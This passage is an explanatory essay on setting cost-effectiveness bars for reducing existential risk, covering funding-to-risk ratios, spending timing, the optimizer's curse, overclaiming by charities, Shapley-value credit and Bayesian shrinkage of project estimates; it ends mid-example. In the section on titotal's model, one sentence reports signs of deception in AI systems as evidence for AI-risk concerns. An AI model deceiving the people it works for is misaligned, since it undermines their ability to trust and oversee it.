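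The best reply is that minimum sizes matter much more for a single project than for a whole field. A laboratory that needs $5 million before it can produce anything needs less than a thousandth of a $9 billion budget. If funders can choose among hundreds of such projects, pay for each one in full and start with the best, returns to total funding will still diminish. An intermediate view, from a comment on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety*, is that returns are probably roughly logarithmic on average, but the real curve is very hard to determine and could easily have stretches where returns increase.

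Fair bets would restore the floor even in the $10 billion example. The funder could pay for the $80 million project and then stake the remaining $9.92 billion on a 99.2% chance of having $10 billion again. The expected reduction would be 10 + 0.992 × 500, or 506 basis points, compared with 500 without the project. Nobody offers such bets on billions of dollars, but small donors can make fair bets by pooling their money and drawing lots for who decides how to spend it all.

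### Risk that money cannot remove

The ratio covers all existential risk, but funders may be unable to reduce some of it, however much they spend. Ord's total includes dangers from unforeseen technologies, which a grant can hardly target, and a grant may have no influence on a government's secret military programme.

If *m* is the fraction of the risk that money can remove, the ratio becomes

*F*/(*m* × *r*)

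If only a third of Ord's 1,700 basis points is removable, the $9 billion should be divided by 567 basis points, which raises the benchmark from $5.3 million to $15.9 million per basis point. A project that costs $10 million per basis point fails the original benchmark but passes the corrected one. A project that uses 1% of the money has to remove 1% of the removable risk, which is 5.7 basis points instead of 17.

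*m* is difficult to choose because it could mean the fraction of the risk that any imaginable sum could remove, or the fraction that this particular budget will remove. The second meaning gives a much higher price. On the 2021 respondent's answers, $50 billion removes 700 of 1,700 basis points, so *m* is 41% and the formula gives $71 million. But this is just the average price again, and it relies on the respondent's estimate of what the money achieves. The ratio was attractive because it avoided that estimate. A funder can keep this advantage by setting *m* at the largest fraction that seems possible, but the result is a floor that is probably well below the true price.

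### Labour, governments and AI companies

Sempere acknowledges in a footnote that money may not be what limits the work. Zhang wrote in 2021 that the part of the movement concerned with the long-term future had far more human capital than financial capital. If so, the ratio needs two corrections. Many of the people involved could earn much more elsewhere, so their work costs more than their salaries. Some of them will also become donors, which adds to future funding.

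Suppose funders have $9 billion in cash, and people in the field will forgo another $9 billion in pay by working there. If total risk is 1,700 basis points, counting the forgone pay doubles the ratio from $5.3 million to $10.6 million per basis point. A project's costs then have to include the pay its staff forgo. If a project needs $10 million in grants, its staff forgo another $10 million, and it removes 2.5 basis points, it costs $4 million per basis point in cash and $8 million in full. Each figure is below the corresponding ratio, so the project beats the benchmark either way. Someone who compared its full cost with the cash ratio would wrongly reject it.

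A shortage of skilled people can raise the marginal price much further. If 20 researchers can each train five newcomers a year, the field can absorb 100 newcomers a year. Funding a 101st place will buy very little until more people are trained to teach.

Governments and AI companies also affect the risk. Governments spend billions of dollars a year on biodefence and nuclear non-proliferation, and AI companies do their own safety research. Suppose the risk would be 1,700 basis points if nobody acted, and governments and companies will remove 700 whatever philanthropists do. Philanthropists can then remove at most 1,000, and the ratio for their $9 billion rises from $5.3 million to $9 million per basis point. Companies can also increase the risk by building more dangerous systems, which would lower the ratio.

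A grant can look extremely cheap when it persuades a government to spend money. Suppose $10 million of research persuades a government to adopt a $1 billion programme that removes 20 basis points. The philanthropist has paid $500,000 per basis point, a tenth of the ratio. The floor still holds, because the proof already includes risk that a grant removes by changing what others do. Spending the whole $9 billion at that price would remove 18,000 basis points, more than ten times the risk that exists, so such opportunities must run out long before funders have spent it all.

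The government in this example might also claim the 20 basis points. Together, the two parties spent $1.01 billion, or about $50 million per basis point. The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, is one way to divide the credit. Each contributor's share is the average amount it adds on joining, taken over every order in which the contributors could have joined. If the research and the programme are both essential, the first to join adds nothing and the second adds all 20 basis points, so each averages 10. If a company's cooperation is also essential, each of the three gets 6.7, and the philanthropist's cost rises to $1.5 million per basis point.

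Nobody can observe all the worlds needed to calculate real Shapley values for existential risk. As a rough substitute, Sempere suggests reducing an estimate in proportion to the number of people or steps that a project depends on. Full credit is still right when the government has already committed itself and needs only the research, because paying for the research then removes all 20 basis points. But a funder who divides *F* by a single figure for total risk can't let several parties each claim the same reduction in full.

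### A stock of money and a century of risk

*F* is money that exists now, while *r* builds up over a hundred years, during which the money can earn a return. Invested at 5% a year after inflation, $9 billion yields $450 million a year, or $45 billion over a century. Dividing that by 1,700 basis points gives $26.5 million per basis point, five times the usual ratio. But a dollar spent later is worth less than a dollar now. At 5%, one dollar grows to about seven in 40 years, so a basis point that costs $26.5 million in 40 years can be funded with $3.8 million today. Investment returns don't raise the floor as long as the funder states every price in today's money.

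Expected gifts from future donors raise the ratio. If funders expect gifts worth another $20 billion in today's money, *F* is $29 billion and the ratio is $17 million. The bar should change only if the gifts differ from what funders expected, because *F* already includes the expected gifts.

The floor can fail when the money arrives after the risk. Suppose $9 billion is available now and $40 billion, in today's money, will arrive in 20 years. Those 20 years contain 1,200 of the 1,700 basis points of risk.

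| Period | Money | Risk | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next 20 years | $9 billion | 1,200 basis points | $7.5 million |
| The 80 years after that | $40 billion | 500 basis points | $80 million |
| Whole century | $49 billion | 1,700 basis points | $28.8 million |

A funder who applies the century's ratio today will accept projects at $20 million per basis point, even if the $9 billion could have bought reductions at $7.5 million. The proof assumes that funders can spend any dollar at the best moment, but they can't spend money they don't yet have. They could borrow against later gifts, but few lenders would accept unpromised gifts as collateral.

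Near-term risk can also raise the price. Training researchers and building organisations takes years, so a funder who has to spend $9 billion in three years will run out of good projects sooner than one who has thirty years to spend it.

Several models address how fast funders should spend. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. It tentatively concluded that funders should together spend at least 5% of their capital each year on reducing AI risk, and in some cases up to 35%. It estimated that they were spending no more than 3% a year. Earlier work, which it reviews, had emphasised investing first and spending more later.

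A model in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* favours slower spending. In this model, funders should save everything while AGI is very unlikely within the decade, spend about 3% a year once the median estimate of its arrival is a few decades away or less, and slow down again if that date passes without AGI. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* adds that the best spending rate is at most 5% a year even if AGI is likely soon, and warns that any of the model's assumptions could easily be wrong.

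These rates imply very different bars. Ignoring investment returns, a funder who spends 3% of the remaining capital each year has used 14% of it after five years, while one who spends 35% has used 88%. The faster spender has to accept more expensive projects now. Yet a poor schedule may lose fairly little. Cook and Corlouer find that in most cases the best schedule does only 5% to 15% better than spending just the interest. By comparison, a funder who pays twice the necessary price for each basis point of risk reduction loses half the reduction the money could have bought.

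The 2021 respondent noted that anyone who cares about total risk, not just risk this century, should divide the price by the chance of avoiding a catastrophe after the first hundred years. By Ord's guesses, that chance is about 60%, so $154 million per basis point of risk this century becomes about $257 million per basis point of total risk.

### Estimates that already include the spending

The *r* in the ratio should be the risk if these funders spent nothing and everyone else acted as expected. Many published estimates are forecasts of what will actually happen, so they leave out the risk that these funders will remove.

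Suppose the risk would be 3,000 basis points without the philanthropists' $9 billion and 1,000 with it. The correct ratio divides the $9 billion by 3,000, which gives $3 million per basis point. The money removes 2,000 basis points, so the average price is $4.5 million. Dividing instead by the forecast of 1,000, the risk that remains after the money is spent, gives $9 million. If returns are constant, the marginal price is also $4.5 million, half of that supposed floor.

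The error breaks the floor only in some cases. If the spending lowers risk from *r*<sub>0</sub> to *r*<sub>1</sub>, diminishing returns guarantee a marginal price of at least

*F*/(*r*<sub>0</sub> − *r*<sub>1</sub>)

The average cost per basis point removed can be lower than *F*/*r*<sub>1</sub> only if the spending removes more risk than it leaves. Ord's estimate of 1,700 basis points allows for the efforts he expected people to make. He thought the risk would be about twice as high if people carried on as usual, so those efforts would remove about as much risk as they leave. Governments, companies and the public would make many of them, so philanthropists would remove less than 1,700 basis points. Dividing philanthropists' money by 1,700 therefore gives a valid lower bound on their average cost.

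The baseline also matters when people combine figures from different sources. The respondent's 17% is the risk if the movement loses all its money, and 10% is the risk if it keeps the money. Ord's figure is almost the same as the 17%, but it assumes the world makes serious efforts to reduce the risk, so it implies a more dangerous world than the respondent's estimates do. Asking forecasters for the risk both with and without the spending, as the imagined-loss method does, avoids this confusion.

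### Separate risks do not simply add up

Suppose humanity faces two independent risks of 50% each. The chance of surviving both is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, so the total risk is 75%. Eliminating one risk lowers the total by only 25 percentage points, to 50%, because in half the cases where this prevents one catastrophe, the other happens anyway. Eliminating the remaining risk then lowers the total by 50 points, to zero.

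If each risk costs $1 billion to eliminate, the price falls as funders go on:

| Money spent | Total risk | Price per basis point since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 75% | |
| $1 billion | 50% | $400,000 |
| $2 billion | 0% | $200,000 |

The funding-to-risk ratio is $2 billion divided by 7,500 basis points, or about $267,000 per basis point, which is higher than the marginal price of $200,000. Returns have increased even though neither risk has a fixed cost or a minimum scale. The effect almost disappears with two risks of 10%, where the total risk is 19%, the ratio is $1.05 million and the marginal price is $1 million.

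#### How people divide money among several risks

Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, tested whether people allow for this. Participants imagined running an organisation that reduces existential risk and divided a hypothetical $100 million among three independent threats. For each threat, they saw the probability of disaster and how much spending the whole budget on that threat would lower it. Their goal was to minimise the chance that any of the disasters happened.

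The best allocation depends on the current chance of surviving each threat (*s*) and how much that chance would increase if the threat received the whole budget (*a*). Threats with a lower *s*/*a* should get more money. Suppose there are two threats, with survival chances of 40% and 60%, and spending the full $100 million budget on either would add 30 percentage points to its survival chance. The funder should spend about $83 million on the first and $17 million on the second, which raises both chances to 65% and gives a 42.25% chance of surviving both threats. An even split gives 41.25%.

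The rule can favour improvements that look small. If the chances of surviving two risks are 4% and 40%, raising the 4% to 9% is better than raising the 40% to 80%, because the chance of surviving both becomes 3.6% (9% × 40%) rather than 3.2% (4% × 80%).

For the first experiment, in November 2023, Elga and colleagues recruited 1,199 people in the United States through an online platform. They analysed responses from the 783 who finished and passed an attention check. Each participant solved six problems from a set of 120. On average, participants spread the money more evenly than they should have. They mostly gave more to threats that money could reduce easily, but gave too little to the threats humanity was least likely to survive. According to a simple model fitted to their choices, they gave the effect of money about 80% of the weight that the best allocations required, and the chance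 of survival about 27%.

A second experiment, in January 2024, presented the same problems in two other ways. One version gave the chances of avoiding each disaster instead of the chances of suffering it, and 797 of its 1,201 recruits passed the check. The other also gave the factor by which the full budget would multiply each chance of survival, which the best rule requires. Only 492 of its 1,203 recruits passed, so many people probably found it confusing. Those who passed still did no better, and their choices correlated at 0.90 with those in the first experiment. The correlation for the version without the factor was 0.83.

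Those correlations are the best evidence that the wording made little difference. The paper also reports no difference between the average allocations, but that was guaranteed, because the three shares always add up to the whole budget and so average a third in every version.

Elga and colleagues recommend that decision-makers compare complete plans for dividing the money, each with its effect on total risk, instead of judging projects one at a time by risk reduction per dollar. They note that their participants were members of the public, and that policymakers might choose differently. Elga and colleagues also assumed constant returns within each threat, which is unrealistic. With diminishing returns, a funder has more reason to spread money across threats than the participants had.

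The experiments used much larger risks than most funders believe they face. In one example, the disasters had probabilities of 98%, 91% and 57%, which left less than a 0.1% chance of avoiding all three. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that adding the risks together is nearly accurate when each is 10% or less. Elga (2025) agreed that the difference is modest in that case. If the chances of surviving two risks are 90% and 99%, a small increase in the lower chance improves overall survival more than an equal increase in the higher one, and the gain is about 10% larger. If the lower chance is 80%, the gain is about 24% larger.

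If a funder accepts Ord's estimate of 10% for AI risk, removing one basis point of asteroid risk lowers the combined risk by about 0.9 basis points. If the funder puts AI risk at 50%, it lowers the combined risk by only half a basis point, so an asteroid project costs twice as much per basis point of combined risk as it does per basis point of asteroid risk.

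## Why people overestimate their own projects

A funder who has chosen a benchmark still needs an estimate of what each project achieves, and that estimate often comes from the people who run or propose the project. These estimates tend to be too high, partly because of biases such as fondness for one's own plans. But they would be too high on average even if everyone judged without bias, because people don't choose their projects at random.

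### Choosing the project with the highest estimate

Suppose a charity can run one of two projects. Each would cost $100 million and reduce existential risk by 2 basis points, or $50 million per basis point. The charity doesn't know the true reduction. Its estimate for each project is equally likely to be 1 or 3 basis points, so its estimates are unbiased and average 2. It picks the project with the higher estimate, or either one if they tie.

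| Estimate for project A | Estimate for project B | Estimate for the chosen project |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the two errors are independent, each row is equally likely, and the estimate for the chosen project averages 2.5 basis points. So on average, the charity expects 25% more than it will get. If a funder will pay at most $45 million per basis point, neither project qualifies, but three times out of four the charity will honestly report a cost of $33 million per basis point.

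James Smith and Robert Winkler described this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). The option with the highest estimate tends to be one whose estimate is too high. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that works for any number of options. Write *e* for an estimate and *t* for the true value, and let *w* be the project with the highest estimate and *b* the project that is really best. Then

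*e<sub>w</sub>* − *t<sub>w</sub>* ≥ *e<sub>w</sub>* − *t<sub>b</sub>* ≥ *e<sub>b</sub>* − *t<sub>b</sub>*

The first step holds because *b* is worth at least as much as *w*, and the second because *w* has the highest estimate. The last expression is the error in the estimate for *b*, which averages zero if estimates are unbiased. The error for the chosen project is always at least as large, so its average can't be negative.

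The optimizer's curse grows with the number of options people consider and the noise in their estimates. Smith and Winkler considered options of equal value whose estimates have independent, normally distributed errors. With two options, the highest estimate is too high by 0.56 standard deviations on average. With three it is too high by 0.85, and with ten by 1.54.

The curse is weaker when the options really differ, because the best one is then chosen more often. When the true values of three options are one standard deviation apart, the best option is chosen 73% of the time, and the chosen option's estimate is still too high by 0.54 standard deviations. The 2006 paper gave 0.22 for this case, but a correction by Smith and Winkler (2007) traced that figure to an error in their simulation. With a gap of two standard deviations, the best option is chosen 92% of the time, and the excess falls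 to 0.21.

Shared errors also weaken the curse. Suppose both of the charity's estimates depend on the same guess about the size of AI risk, so they are either both too high or both too low. Then only the first and last rows of the table can occur, and the estimate for the chosen project averages the correct 2 basis points. The curse may therefore be weaker for someone choosing among AI projects than for someone choosing among projects on AI, pandemics and nuclear war, because those estimates share fewer assumptions.

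### The founder who believes in the idea most

Selection happens again when people decide who will carry out an idea. Suppose ten people independently consider a $100 million project that would reduce existential risk by 5 basis points, or $20 million per basis point. Their estimates of the reduction are unbiased, with a standard deviation of 2 basis points. The highest estimate will average about 8.1 basis points (5 + 1.54 × 2), or roughly $12 million per basis point, and the person who made it is the most likely to start a charity. The other nine estimates will average about 4.7 basis points, but a funder never hears from those nine people because they work on other things.

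The founder may also have picked the idea from several. If ten people each consider ten equally good ideas, and only the highest of the 100 estimates leads to a new charity, that estimate will be about 2.5 standard deviations too high. If the standard deviation is 2 basis points, a project that reduces existential risk by 5 basis points will look as if it reduces it by 10.

Bidders at an auction face a similar problem, since winning means that everyone else thought the item was worth less. The blogger titotal (2026), in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, notes that companies therefore bid less than they believe an item is worth. Similarly, a founder who is the only person who wants to start a project may be overestimating its value.

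But a high estimate can be right. The founder may have worked in the field for years and know of an opportunity that the other nine have missed. If the ten estimates differ because some people know more, the highest may be the most accurate. A funder can't tell from the number alone whether it reflects knowledge or luck, but can ask what the founder knows that the others don't.

Funders also see fewer of the people who underestimate their own projects. Someone whose project would reduce existential risk by 5 basis points, but who expects a reduction of 2, may never apply. A few such people apply anyway, perhaps because a colleague urged them to, and a funder who discounts every application by the same amount will undervalue theirs.

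### The curse applied to existential risks

titotal uses the optimizer's curse to question estimates of the risks themselves. People have considered many possible threats to humanity and ranked them, and Ord's list puts AI first at 1 in 10. If the estimates are very noisy, the threat at the top is probably there partly because of an error.

To see how large the error could be, titotal simulated an evaluator who ranks 100 threats by estimated probability. The threats' true probabilities follow a power law that starts at 1 in 10 million, so about a tenth of them exceed 1 in a million and about a hundredth exceed 1 in 100,000. The simulation multiplies each true probability by a random error, large enough that about a third of the estimates are wrong by a factor of more than 100. In one run, the top-ranked threat had an estimated probability of 6.64% and a true probability of 0.00002%.

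| Settings | Median overestimate of the top threat |
|---|---|
| 100 threats, typical error a factor of 100 | 50,000 to 100,000 times (titotal gives several figures) |
| 10 threats | about 1,000 times |
| 1,000 threats | about 1 million times |
| Evaluator underestimates every threat 1,000-fold on average | about 10 times |
| Flatter power law, typical error a factor of about 30 | more than 100 times |

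titotal added the last row after a commenter objected to the first. The commenter pointed out that the true probabilities in the default model mostly lie within a factor of 100 of one another while the errors span eight orders of magnitude, so the settings explain the result. With the flatter power law, the true probabilities in one run spanned seven orders of magnitude. The overestimate shrank a great deal but didn't disappear.

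Another commenter objected that the model excludes high-probability threats by assumption. The arithmetic supports this, since under the default settings there is about a 0.1% chance that any of the 100 threats has a true probability above 1%. An estimate of 10% is therefore almost certainly a mistake in the model, but only because of titotal's assumptions. The headline figure of a 50,000-fold overestimate also can't apply to a substantial risk. Since no estimate can exceed 100%, the threat's true probability would have to be below 0.002%.

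titotal considers the power law the weakest part of the model. It comes from data on the sizes of events such as earthquakes and wars, and nobody knows whether the probabilities of different extinction threats follow the same pattern. The model also treats errors as independent, which probably exaggerates the curse, and no one can check its results against real extinctions.

titotal also suggests that a small group overestimated AI risk early on and passed the error to the effective altruism movement, which would explain why the same few threats top every list. The second commenter replied that many researchers came to worry about AI separately and for stated reasons, and that later evidence, such as signs of deception in AI systems, has supported their concerns. If so, the researchers' agreement is some evidence that the estimates aren't just noise.

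The size of titotal's correction therefore depends on assumptions that nobody can test. The direction is easier to accept, especially for comparisons between well-understood and speculative threats. One version of the model had 50 threats of each kind, identical except that the estimates for the speculative ones were noisier. The top speculative threat looked 175 times as dangerous as the top well-understood one but was actually only a quarter as dangerous.

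An error in the estimate of total AI risk causes a proportional error in the estimate of a project's impact. A team that expects to remove 1% of AI risk will claim 10 basis points if it accepts Ord's figure of 10%. If the true risk is a tenth of Ord's figure, the project removes 1 basis point, even if the team is right that it will remove 1% of the risk.

### Optimistic plans

People commit the planning fallacy when they expect their own project to go to plan even though they know that most similar projects have run late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would submit their final theses. The 33 who finished within the next two terms had predicted 34 days on average and took 56. Only 30% of the students finished by the date they thought most likely. Fewer than half finished even by the date they had predicted if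 everything went as badly as possible.

The predictions were still useful for guessing which students would finish first, even if the dates themselves were unreliable. Students who expected to take longer generally did, and the correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.77.

Later experiments in the same paper help explain the optimism. People who reported their thoughts while making a prediction mostly described how they would do the work and rarely mentioned how earlier work had gone. Asking them to recall similar assignments made no difference. The optimism disappeared only when they also had to work out how those experiences applied to the new task.

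Outsiders made the opposite mistake. Buehler and colleagues asked 123 other students to predict when someone else would finish a computer assignment, after seeing that person's own prediction. The people doing the assignment expected to take 5.5 days on average and took 6.8, while the outsiders expected them to take 8.5. The outsiders' predictions were off by 2.7 days on average and the students' own by 1.8, a difference that could be due to chance. A funder who replaces a charity's forecast with an outsider's may remove the optimism without making the forecast more accurate.

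The planning fallacy probably applies to charities, at least for time and cost. *Backward planning*, a later paper, cites studies that found it in personal, academic and work-related tasks. If a charity spends at a steady rate and underestimates its timetable as badly as the thesis students did, a project it priced at $4 million will cost about $6.5 million, and the price per basis point will rise by the same 64%.

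The experiments don't show how much people overestimate the benefits of their work. Students learn within months whether their predictions were right, but people who work on existential risk never learn how many basis points of risk a project removed, so they are less able to correct their estimates from experience.

### Founders' odds and shares of joint work

For *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success* (1988), Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg surveyed 2,994 people who had recently become business owners. 81% put their own chance of success at 7 in 10 or better, but only 39% thought businesses like theirs had a chance that high. A third put their own chance at 10 in 10. Owners who seemed poorly prepared were as optimistic as those who seemed well prepared.

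Some of this overconfidence may be due to selection, because people who expected to fail would not have started a business. The owners had also already committed to their businesses, which gave them a reason to reassure themselves. Both explanations apply to somebody who has left a job to found a charity. But a business owner eventually finds out whether customers will pay, while an existential-risk charity can continue for as long as donors believe in it, so its founder may stay overconfident for longer.

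Ross and Sicoly studied a different error in *Egocentric Biases in Availability and Attribution* (1979). In one study, they asked both spouses in 37 married couples to estimate each spouse's share of the responsibility for 20 household activities. For 16 of the activities, the spouses' claimed shares added up to more than 100%. One of those activities was causing arguments, so the spouses weren't simply trying to look good. They also remembered more examples of their own contributions than of their partners'.

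Memory could have the same effect on organisations. Suppose two groups worked for the same change in government policy. Each remembers its own meetings and drafts and knows little about the other's, so both may sincerely claim 70% of the credit. Organisations usually see less of each other's work than married couples do, which could make the overclaiming worse, though Ross and Sicoly's studies can't show whether it does.

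### When every group can claim the whole effect

Groups can claim more risk reduction in total than they achieved, even if they all remember their work correctly. Suppose one group designs a system for screening orders of synthetic DNA, a second persuades a government to require it, and a third trains the inspectors. Each spends $10 million. Together they remove 3 basis points of existential risk, but the system would remove nothing without any one of them, so each can claim all 3 basis points.

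Each group can truthfully say that all 3 basis points depended on it, so each will calculate a price of $3.3 million per basis point. But the three claims add up to 9 basis points, three times what the groups achieved. The groups spent $30 million in total to remove 3 basis points, so the actual price was $10 million per basis point.

Dividing the credit by Shapley value avoids the triple counting. The three groups are equally essential, so each gets credit for 1 basis point, which gives the correct price of $10 million.

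The triple counting can lead funders to the wrong project. Suppose the $30 million could instead pay for projects that cost $5 million per basis point and need no partners. Three funders who each support one of the groups will each think they are paying only $3.3 million per basis point. Together they will remove 3 basis points when they could have removed 6. Sempere gives a more extreme case in *Shapley values* (2019). Twenty people can each be an essential part of a project worth 100 units, or each do something worth 10 units alone. If they all compare 100 with 10, they choose the joint project and produce 100 units instead of 200.

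Asking what would have happened without a contributor can also give that person too little credit. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus independently at about the same time, so the world would still have had it if one of them had not. That test gives neither man any credit, while the Shapley value gives each of them half. Or suppose an organisation has a job worth 100 units and three equally good applicants. Each applicant can reason that someone else would have done the job just as well and put their own effect at zero, while the Shapley value gives each of them about 8 units and the organisation 75. Some people who underestimate their own work may be reasoning this way.

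Shapley values also have a weakness, because they depend on how one counts the contributors. In one of Sempere's invented examples, an Indian state spends $60 million to vaccinate 30% of its 10 million people. A charity then spends $100,000 on reminders, which raises the share to 35%.

| How one divides the credit | People credited to the charity | Cost per vaccination |
|---|---|---|
| The charity takes credit for the whole increase | 500,000 | $0.20 |
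| Shapley value, with the government as one body | 250,000 | $0.40 |
| Shapley value, with the government as ten essential bodies | about 45,000 | $2.20 |

The charity's cost per vaccination is eleven times as high in the last row as in the first, although the reminders are the same. A charity that wants to look cost-effective can report the first row's figure without saying anything false.

### Effects and costs that estimates leave out

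Some of a project's apparent results would have happened anyway. Suppose a programme spends $2 million to train ten safety researchers, seven of whom would have entered the field without it. The programme has added three researchers at about $667,000 each, but its staff may report ten researchers at $200,000 each to donors. The staff know who took part, but they would have to guess what the participants would otherwise have done, and they have little reason to choose a guess that makes the programme look less effective.

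Estimates can also leave out possible harm, as Sempere's does for AI safety research. If a project has a 60% chance of removing 2 basis points of risk and a 40% chance of adding 1, counting the bad outcome as no effect gives an expected reduction of 1.2 basis points instead of 0.8.

Leaving out costs has the same result. *List of ways in which cost-effectiveness estimates can be misleading* (saulius, 2019) includes an example from Nothing But Nets, a charity that distributes bed nets against malaria. According to an old post on its blog, $100 would save ten lives, or $10 a life. A net costs about $10, but most nets don't save a life, so the cost of each life saved must include the cost of those nets. GiveWell estimated a cost of about $3,500 a life for a similar charity, 350 times as much.

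Estimates for existential-risk work can be wrong in the same way. If one policy campaign in 50 succeeds, the cost of a success includes the 49 failures. saulius also mentions campaign estimates that include the cost of winning a company's promise but omit the later cost of making the company keep it. A group that persuades a government to pass a safety law has the same later cost if nobody enforces the law without pressure.

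Some omissions make a project look worse than it is. As saulius points out, people often leave out benefits that are hard to quantify. A failed project may teach others what to avoid, and a grant from a respected funder may persuade other donors to contribute. A training programme that counts only its graduates' published papers will miss the graduate who later runs a good organisation. A charity whose benefits are mostly of this kind may report a price that is too high, and a funder who picks the lowest reported prices will favour work whose effects are easy to measure.

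### The need to raise money

Charities depend on donors, and a more impressive estimate may bring in more money. saulius thinks a charity may exaggerate its impact for this reason, intentionally or not, and adds that people often join a charity because they are unusually excited about its work. Outside evaluators don't fully solve the problem, because they get most of their information from the charity, which is likely to provide whatever makes it look good.

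Publishing a funding bar may increase the pressure to overestimate. If applicants know that a funder will pay up to $100 million per basis point, a team whose first estimate is $130 million has a strong reason to look for benefits it missed, while a team that starts at $70 million can stop. Every benefit the first team adds may be real, but if applicants recheck their estimates only when the results disappoint them, the remaining errors will mostly be in their favour.

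A commenter on titotal's analysis argued that when a donor is known to fund whatever scores highest on some measure, others will supply estimates that score well on it, perhaps without meaning to deceive. The commenter suggested that dividing money among several good options limits the damage.

However, applicants don't always benefit from dishonesty. A charity that applies to the same funder every year has a reputation to protect, and a funder may trust a modest estimate more than a spectacular one. Some applicants may therefore understate their expected results to avoid disappointing anyone later.

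### Evidence from existential-risk work

Several people in the field assume that this bias exists. SoGive has warned that charities' own cost-effectiveness estimates are likely to be biased. In 2021, Zhang cited the optimizer's curse when he raised his price estimate in case he was biased towards the unnamed project it was based on. But he made the adjustment by intuition, and nobody can compare his estimate with an outsider's.

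*Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes compared to artificial general intelligence safety* (2022) is the most detailed published comparison by people with a stake in the answer. Resilient foods, such as mushrooms, are foods that people could produce if smoke from a nuclear war or a huge volcanic eruption blocked the sunlight that crops need. David Denkenberger, who wrote the paper with three co-authors, founded the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which works on such foods.

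One model treats each input as a range and runs many times with random draws. One version took some inputs from a survey of researchers who study global catastrophic risks, and another used one author's judgement.

| Source of inputs | Confidence that the next dollar does more good in resilient foods | The same for the 100 millionth dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of researchers | about 99% | about 86% |
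| One of the authors | about 99% | about 95% |

The survey is a safeguard, and it made the result for the 100 millionth dollar less certain without reversing it. But the modelers still chose the model's structure and which questions to ask. They acknowledged that uncertainty about the model itself greatly reduced their overall confidence.

Critics can also question the inputs. Some scientists doubt that a nuclear war would cool the climate severely, and if they are right, resilient foods would prevent fewer deaths. A famine that killed billions might also leave enough survivors to rebuild, in which case preventing it would do little to reduce existential risk. Ord estimates that the existential risk from AI is 100 times the risk from nuclear war. If resilient foods addressed only nuclear war, a dollar spent on them would reduce existential risk more than a dollar spent on AI safety only if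 the fraction of nuclear risk it removed were more than 100 times the fraction of AI risk removed by the AI safety dollar. This is possible, because very few people work on resilient foods and the first dollars in a field may achieve a lot, but an outsider would want to check it.

Outside evaluations aren't always lower than the estimates they review. When SoGive examined Sempere's estimate for AI safety research, it suspected that the field had reduced risk by more than he assumed.

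Discussion doesn't reliably settle such differences. titotal cites a Forecasting Research Institute tournament in which forecasters with different views about catastrophic risks worked in teams. They could earn money by writing persuasive arguments and by predicting one another's answers, yet few changed their minds.

No published study seems to measure how much existential-risk organisations overestimate their own projects. The studies of students, business owners and married couples suggest that these organisations probably do overestimate them, but don't show how much to discount a charity's claim.

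## Correcting a project's own estimate before comparing it

Shrinkage moves each charity's claim towards the typical value for projects of its kind, and noisier claims move further. A funder who expects the claims to be too optimistic could instead divide them all by ten, but that would adjust a rough guess and a careful calculation by the same factor.

*Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), a GiveWell blog post by co-founder Holden Karnofsky, illustrates this kind of correction with BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers by users' reviews. The site treated every beer as if it already had ten reviews at the average score of 3.66 out of 5. A beer with three five-star reviews therefore scored (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66) ÷ 13 = 3.97. A beer with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scored 4.70 and ranked higher, although its raw average was lower.

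### The weight on a claim

A proposal to reduce existential risk has no reviews to count, so the funder has to judge the noise in some other way. Karnofsky asked Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, to work out the mathematics. The resulting note from GiveWell assumes that a claim equals the true value multiplied by a random error. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log(claim) = log(true value) + log(error)

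On a base-10 logarithmic scale, one unit is a factor of ten, so a claim ten times too high is as far from the truth as one ten times too low.

Let *m* be the logarithm of the claim and *μ* the logarithm of the typical value. Before reading the proposal, the funder expects the logarithm of the true value to follow a normal distribution around *μ*, with variance σ<sub>T</sub><sup>2</sup>. The logarithm of the error follows a normal distribution around zero, with variance σ<sub>E</sub><sup>2</sup>. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, then multiplies two bell curves, one centred on *μ* and the other on *m*. The product is another bell curve, and its centre is an average in which each number counts in inverse proportion to its variance:

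corrected value = (*μ*/σ<sub>T</sub><sup>2</sup> + *m*/σ<sub>E</sub><sup>2</sup>) / (1/σ<sub>T</sub><sup>2</sup> + 1/σ<sub>E</sub><sup>2</sup>)

Multiplying the top and bottom by both variances and rearranging gives a simpler form:

corrected value = *μ* + *w* × (*m* − *μ*), where *w* = σ<sub>T</sub><sup>2</sup>/(σ<sub>T</sub><sup>2</sup> + σ<sub>E</sub><sup>2</sup>)

The weight *w* sets what fraction of the gap between the claim and the typical value the funder accepts. It is close to 1 when projects differ a lot and claims are accurate, and close to 0 when projects are similar and claims are noisy.

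The note applies the formula to men's heights, without logarithms. The heights average 69 inches with a standard deviation of 3, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 30. The weight on a measurement is 9/(9 + 900), or about 0.01. A reading of 100 inches therefore gives a corrected height of 69.3 inches, and a reading of 20 inches gives 68.5.

Smith and Winkler proposed the same kind of correction for the optimizer's curse. They pointed out that the correction can change which option looks best, as well as how good that option looks.

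### One proposal worked through

Suppose an organisation asks for $2 million and claims that it will remove one basis point of existential risk. Its claimed price of $2 million per basis point easily beats the funding-to-risk ratio of $5.4 million. To correct the claim, the funder needs three inputs, all of them illustrative assumptions:

- The typical price is $26.7 million per basis point, which is Sempere's median for AI safety research.
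- The standard deviation of true values is 0.5 powers of ten, so about two-thirds of projects really cost between $8.4 million and $84 million per basis point.
- The standard deviation of the error is 1.0 powers of ten, so about two-thirds of claims are within a factor of ten of the truth.

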